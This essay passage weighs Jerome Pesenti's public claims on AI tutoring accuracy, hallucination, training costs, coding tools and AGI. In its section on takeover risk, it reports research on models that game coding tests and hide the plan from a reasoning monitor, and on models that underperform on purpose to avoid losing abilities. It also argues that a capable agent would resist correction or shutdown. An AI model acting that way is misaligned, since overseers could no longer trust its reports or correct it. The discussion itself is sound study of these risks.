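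The two largest school districts in the United States have chosen the opposite policy to his. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Pesenti would presumably reply that students will use it at home anyway, where school rules have little effect. But his own comparison with calculators gives the New York policy some support, because schools commonly teach children to multiply before letting them rely on a calculator, and a ban that stops before high school follows the same order. Most of Sizzle's users, who he said were 15 to 25 years old, would be too old to be affected by New York's ban.

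## What he has said since ChatGPT about errors, risk and AGI

AI makes mistakes that calculators do not, which weakens Pesenti's comparison of the two. In December 2023 the producer of the IoT For All podcast asked him how Sizzle dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact. He said that the app's response was fully accurate about 75 percent of the time, and that the steps were accurate about 90 percent of the time, though the final answer might not be.

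### How often the tutor was wrong

If the 90 percent includes the 75 percent, as his wording suggests, Sizzle solved about 75 of every 100 problems correctly, used a sound method but reached a wrong answer in about 15, and got the steps wrong in the other 10. Wrong steps harm a student more than a wrong answer after correct steps, because the student may keep using the bad method. Someone who needs a tutor will also find it hard to notice either kind of mistake.

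Errors add up over a homework set. If each problem has a 75 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-problem assignment has about a 6 percent chance of being fully correct (0.75^10) and would typically contain two or three errors. Even at 90 percent per problem, only about 35 percent of assignments would be free of errors. Real errors tend to cluster in hard topics, so more assignments would be perfect than if errors were independent, while others would be full of mistakes.

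Pesenti conceded that the app made "maybe too many" mistakes, but he thought it was accurate enough to help students who were stuck, and said that parents and teachers make mistakes too. This is a fair defence if the student would otherwise have given up, but less persuasive if they would have solved the problem alone.

His simplest remedy was to give the LLM a calculator. An LLM asked for 347 × 86 produces the digits of the answer one after another from patterns it has learned, and it can easily get one wrong. If it passes the expression to ordinary software, it gets 29,842 every time. This helps only when the model has set the problem up correctly, so at best it would have fixed the 15 problems in 100 that had good steps and a bad answer. A month later, *Jerome Pesenti of Sizzle AI* (Murray, 2024) listed tools for complex calculations among the app's technology, so Sizzle seems to have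 adopted the remedy quickly.

Pesenti also suggested having the model check its own work, which he said LLMs do fairly well, though it takes longer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, anyone can test a proposed value of x by putting it back into the equation. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time, and its check rejects 80 percent of the wrong solutions and 5 percent of the right ones. About 93 percent of the solutions that pass will then be correct, and the model will have to try again on roughly a quarter of the problems. The gain is smaller if the model has the topic wrong, because the same error may affect the check.

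His last remedy was to collect well-solved problems and train the LLM on them, so that it is less likely to make the mistake in the first place. AI developers have since done something similar on a very large scale. For example, DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025 partly by rewarding it when a program confirmed its answers to mathematics problems.

All of this works best when there is a definite answer to check. Pesenti knew how much harder other subjects are, because one of his teams at Meta had tried to build an algorithm to judge whether news was trustworthy. In a 2024 panel at the VivaTech conference in Paris, available on Dailymotion, he said the company never put it into production because the problem was too hard. Sizzle later offered to teach French history as well as algebra, although a calculator can't check historical accounts, such as those of the Wars of Religion.

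### Whether errors can be eliminated

Pesenti told IoT For All that people would have to accept some mistakes, because "there's no way to get to 100%". But in Fortune (2024), experts called hallucination "obviously solvable", and Raza Habib, a founder of the AI company Humanloop, said he was optimistic that developers could solve it. The linguist Emily Bender had argued the opposite in Fortune (2023), where she predicted that models would still fail even when better tuned, probably in obscure cases where readers were less likely to notice.

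The best account of why models hallucinate came later, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the initial training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after that training. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most tests give no credit for that answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so a model scores better by guessing.

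OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. One answered almost every question and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The other left about half the questions unanswered and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, so it gave slightly fewer correct answers but only about a third as many wrong ones.

So Pesenti's claim is true of accuracy but too strong for hallucination. No system can answer every question correctly, if only because some questions have no available answer, but a system can decline to answer when it is unsure. An AI tutor could do this by telling the student that it is not confident about a step. Sizzle had a commercial reason to avoid this, though, because a student who gets no answer can go to another app.

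Models have become much better at mathematics, where answers follow from rules, since he gave his figures. Google DeepMind reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) that a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. Olympiad problems require full proofs and are far harder than school homework. A tutor that got 98 percent of homework problems right would complete a ten-problem assignment without error about 82 percent of the time.

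The models still make mistakes, and neither solved the sixth Olympiad problem. A wrong sign deep in a long proof would be the kind of obscure failure that Bender predicted. If the author also writes the proof as code, a program such as Lean can check every step, and a proof that passes is about as certain as mathematics gets. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the author meant to prove.

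Sizzle appears never to have updated its 75 percent figure. The app ran on other companies' models, so its accuracy has probably risen as those models improved. But because the app is free, the company has a reason to use cheaper models than the ones that do best on Olympiad problems.

### The risks he worries about

Pesenti's clearest recent statement on takeover risk is one sentence to IoT For All, in which he said he was "not worried about doomer risks, like from the AI taking over", and gave no reason. He said this while explaining his worry that people would use LLMs, which can produce unlimited content, to "spam the world" and leave behind a web that gets steadily worse.

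The dangers he emphasises have shifted somewhat since his Facebook years. In *Jerome Pesenti*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview published in December 2022, bias was still one of his two main complaints about large models. He said that anyone who asked an image generator for a "CEO" or a "fast food worker" would see the bias at once, and that it made the systems unfit for products. His other complaint was that users could not reliably control what the models produced. By February 2024 he was talking more about accuracy and privacy. He told Silicon Republic that the top priority had to be helping billions of users remember AI's limitations, and he called for new legal frameworks that would protect the people who most need it "while not stifling innovation". He did not name a law he wanted or opposed.

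Pesenti said on the VivaTech panel that people engage most with things they strongly like or strongly disapprove of, so a feed that maximises engagement will show them more of both. He once calculated that Meta's algorithms decided "the fate of a thousand lives per day", apparently meaning that people spent about a thousand lifetimes a day watching what the algorithms selected. He thought systems with this much influence needed outside scrutiny. He wanted companies that build LLMs to release the weights (the model's parameters), disclose the training data and let anyone run tests, because the models would be too important to leave to "a handful of people".

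People who worry about an AI takeover can start from the same point about objectives. A recommender system that maximises engagement can do unintended harm, but it can only choose the next video. An AI agent that can write software, use other computers and make long plans could do far more damage pursuing a badly chosen objective. It would also have a reason to resist correction, since changing its goal or switching it off would prevent it from achieving that goal. On this view, takeover risk is the same problem Pesenti left Meta to work on, but in a system capable enough to get around the people who would fix it.

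There was little evidence for this in 2023, but there is more now. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without doing the work. Its written reasoning often included the plan to cheat. When the researchers trained it with a heavy penalty for such reasoning, it kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out. This is the kind of result Pesenti warns about when he says that a system improves only what it is trained to improve.

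A study by the safety organisation Apollo Research is more worrying because some models did badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave several models an arithmetic test and a document warning that developers would remove some of a model's abilities if it scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 did worse with the warning than without it. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage this behaviour, so the result does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Neither case comes close to a takeover, but both show that capable models can work against what people want from them and conceal it, and a takeover would probably require both abilities.

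Pesenti could reply that researchers found both problems by testing the models, in one case from outside the companies that built them, and that more openness would help outsiders find others. That is a good argument for public testing. Releasing a model's weights is a bigger step, because the company cannot recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous, and users can train away its safeguards. Anyone who considers takeover risk negligible can accept these drawbacks to keep a few companies from controlling AI. His case for open models therefore depends partly on a judgement about risk that he has hardly defended.

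### The cost ceiling

Pesenti's 2019 prediction that no experiment would cost nine or ten figures proved wrong within three years. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months after he left Meta. Asked whether the training had cost $100 million, Sam Altman said it had cost more, according to Wired's *OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* (2023). Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about $191 million.

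His more cautious prediction, that costs would stop rising tenfold a year, held up well. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It projects that, at that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

By the end of 2022 Pesenti had in effect abandoned his 2019 forecast that scaling would hit a ceiling because nobody could afford it, though he did not mention the forecast. He told Weights & Biases that scale was "working amazingly well" and that shortly before he left, Meta had switched on one of the world's largest AI computing clusters. It was "staggeringly expensive", he said, but he could not disclose the price. He worried that only a few companies could afford to work at that scale, which would leave universities behind, and he did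 not see how to avoid this "given how well it works".

Pesenti was right that the field needed to "think in terms of optimization" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2019), and in 2022 he still thought developers were wasteful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

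At that rate, developers could match the performance of a $100 million training run for about $35 million a year later and $12.5 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. But Ho and colleagues found that growth in computation contributed even more than better algorithms to the improvement in language models over the period.

### What language models are good for

Pesenti changed his mind most visibly about how useful AI is. In the Weights & Biases interview, he said that when people overhyped AI, he liked to ask them what it had changed in their lives, and that setting a timer by voice did not count. He thought its most successful application so far was advertising, which he found "kind of disappointing". Fourteen months later, he told Silicon Republic that AI would change "the very way we live, learn, work and play". He was then selling an AI product, but he had also seen millions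 of people start using ChatGPT since the earlier interview.

He also became more positive about AI programming tools. In 2022 he called AI code generation "super overstated" and compared it to the autocomplete in Gmail. He agreed that such tools would make people faster but doubted that the speed was worth much. He argued that code that is 99 percent accurate can be worse than none, because finding a bug may take longer than writing the program from scratch. A year later he told IoT For All that GPT-4 and Copilot made developers "literally 30, 50 percent more effective". By then he refused to hire developers who worked without such tools.

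He did not explain where his estimate came from, and trials from those years had conflicting results. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) found that programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server 56 percent faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI on large projects they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster. His estimate was therefore plausible for small new programs but probably too high for complicated old ones.

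LLMs have since gone well beyond it in some cases. *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (Covey-Brandt, 2025) describes how Airbnb used them to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one software testing tool to another in six weeks, a job the company had estimated would take a year and a half by hand. Converting existing code suits AI unusually well because engineers can check the new version against the old one. This gives them some of the assurance that Pesenti was bothered to find missing in 2022.

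### AGI

Pesenti's latest known statement about AGI also comes from the Weights & Biases interview, which appeared about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. He never mentions ChatGPT in it, though, and probably recorded it earlier. He called AGI "a bullshit term" because intelligence is "by definition, never general", and he did not think the field was anywhere close to human intelligence. He placed himself halfway between AGI enthusiasts and Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. He thought Marcus looked foolish for denying obvious progress.

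He admitted that this progress had surprised him and that he would not have predicted it a year earlier. Yet he still thought the field was "1% done", the figure he had given in 2020. He explained that with each advance, researchers discover that intelligence is much wider than they had assumed, so the goal seems to move further away. This may well be how it feels to work on AI, but it makes the estimate almost impossible to test, because the field can stay at 1% indefinitely if every success also enlarges the remaining task.

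A later remark in the interview also conflicts somewhat with his objection to the word "general". He was amazed that the Transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, could handle text and images and also learn to predict the function of proteins, because people have no natural grasp of molecules. The design seemed to him "generic even more than human intelligence". If one method can learn from text, images and proteins, generality is at least useful to measure, whatever one thinks of the term AGI.

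His forecast that human-level AI would not arrive before 2030 cannot yet be judged. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder. If it arrived in 2031, that would fit both forecasts but contradict Pesenti's further suggestion that human-level AI was several decades away. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Pesenti could cite the first remark as an example of the moving goal, but it also suggests that researchers have raised their standards because the models met the old ones.

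Pesenti seems to have said little about AGI in public since 2022. He does not mention it in his interviews with IoT For All or Sarlin, or on the VivaTech panel. Ed Post's *AI and Education*, an undated summary of a video conversation from Pesenti's time at Sizzle, lists concerns about AI "becoming too advanced" among the topics but does not give his opinion.

His former colleague Yann LeCun has been much more outspoken. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found his own company, and at Davos in January 2026 he complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled" (Fortune, 2026). He argued that LLMs succeed because language is easy, but that they do not cope with the physical world, and that this is why there are still no domestic robots. LeCun's company depends on a different approach, so he has good reason to keep making this argument. Pesenti's company depended on LLMs, and his interviewers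 mostly asked him about homework, so his silence is poor evidence of whether he has changed his mind about AGI.
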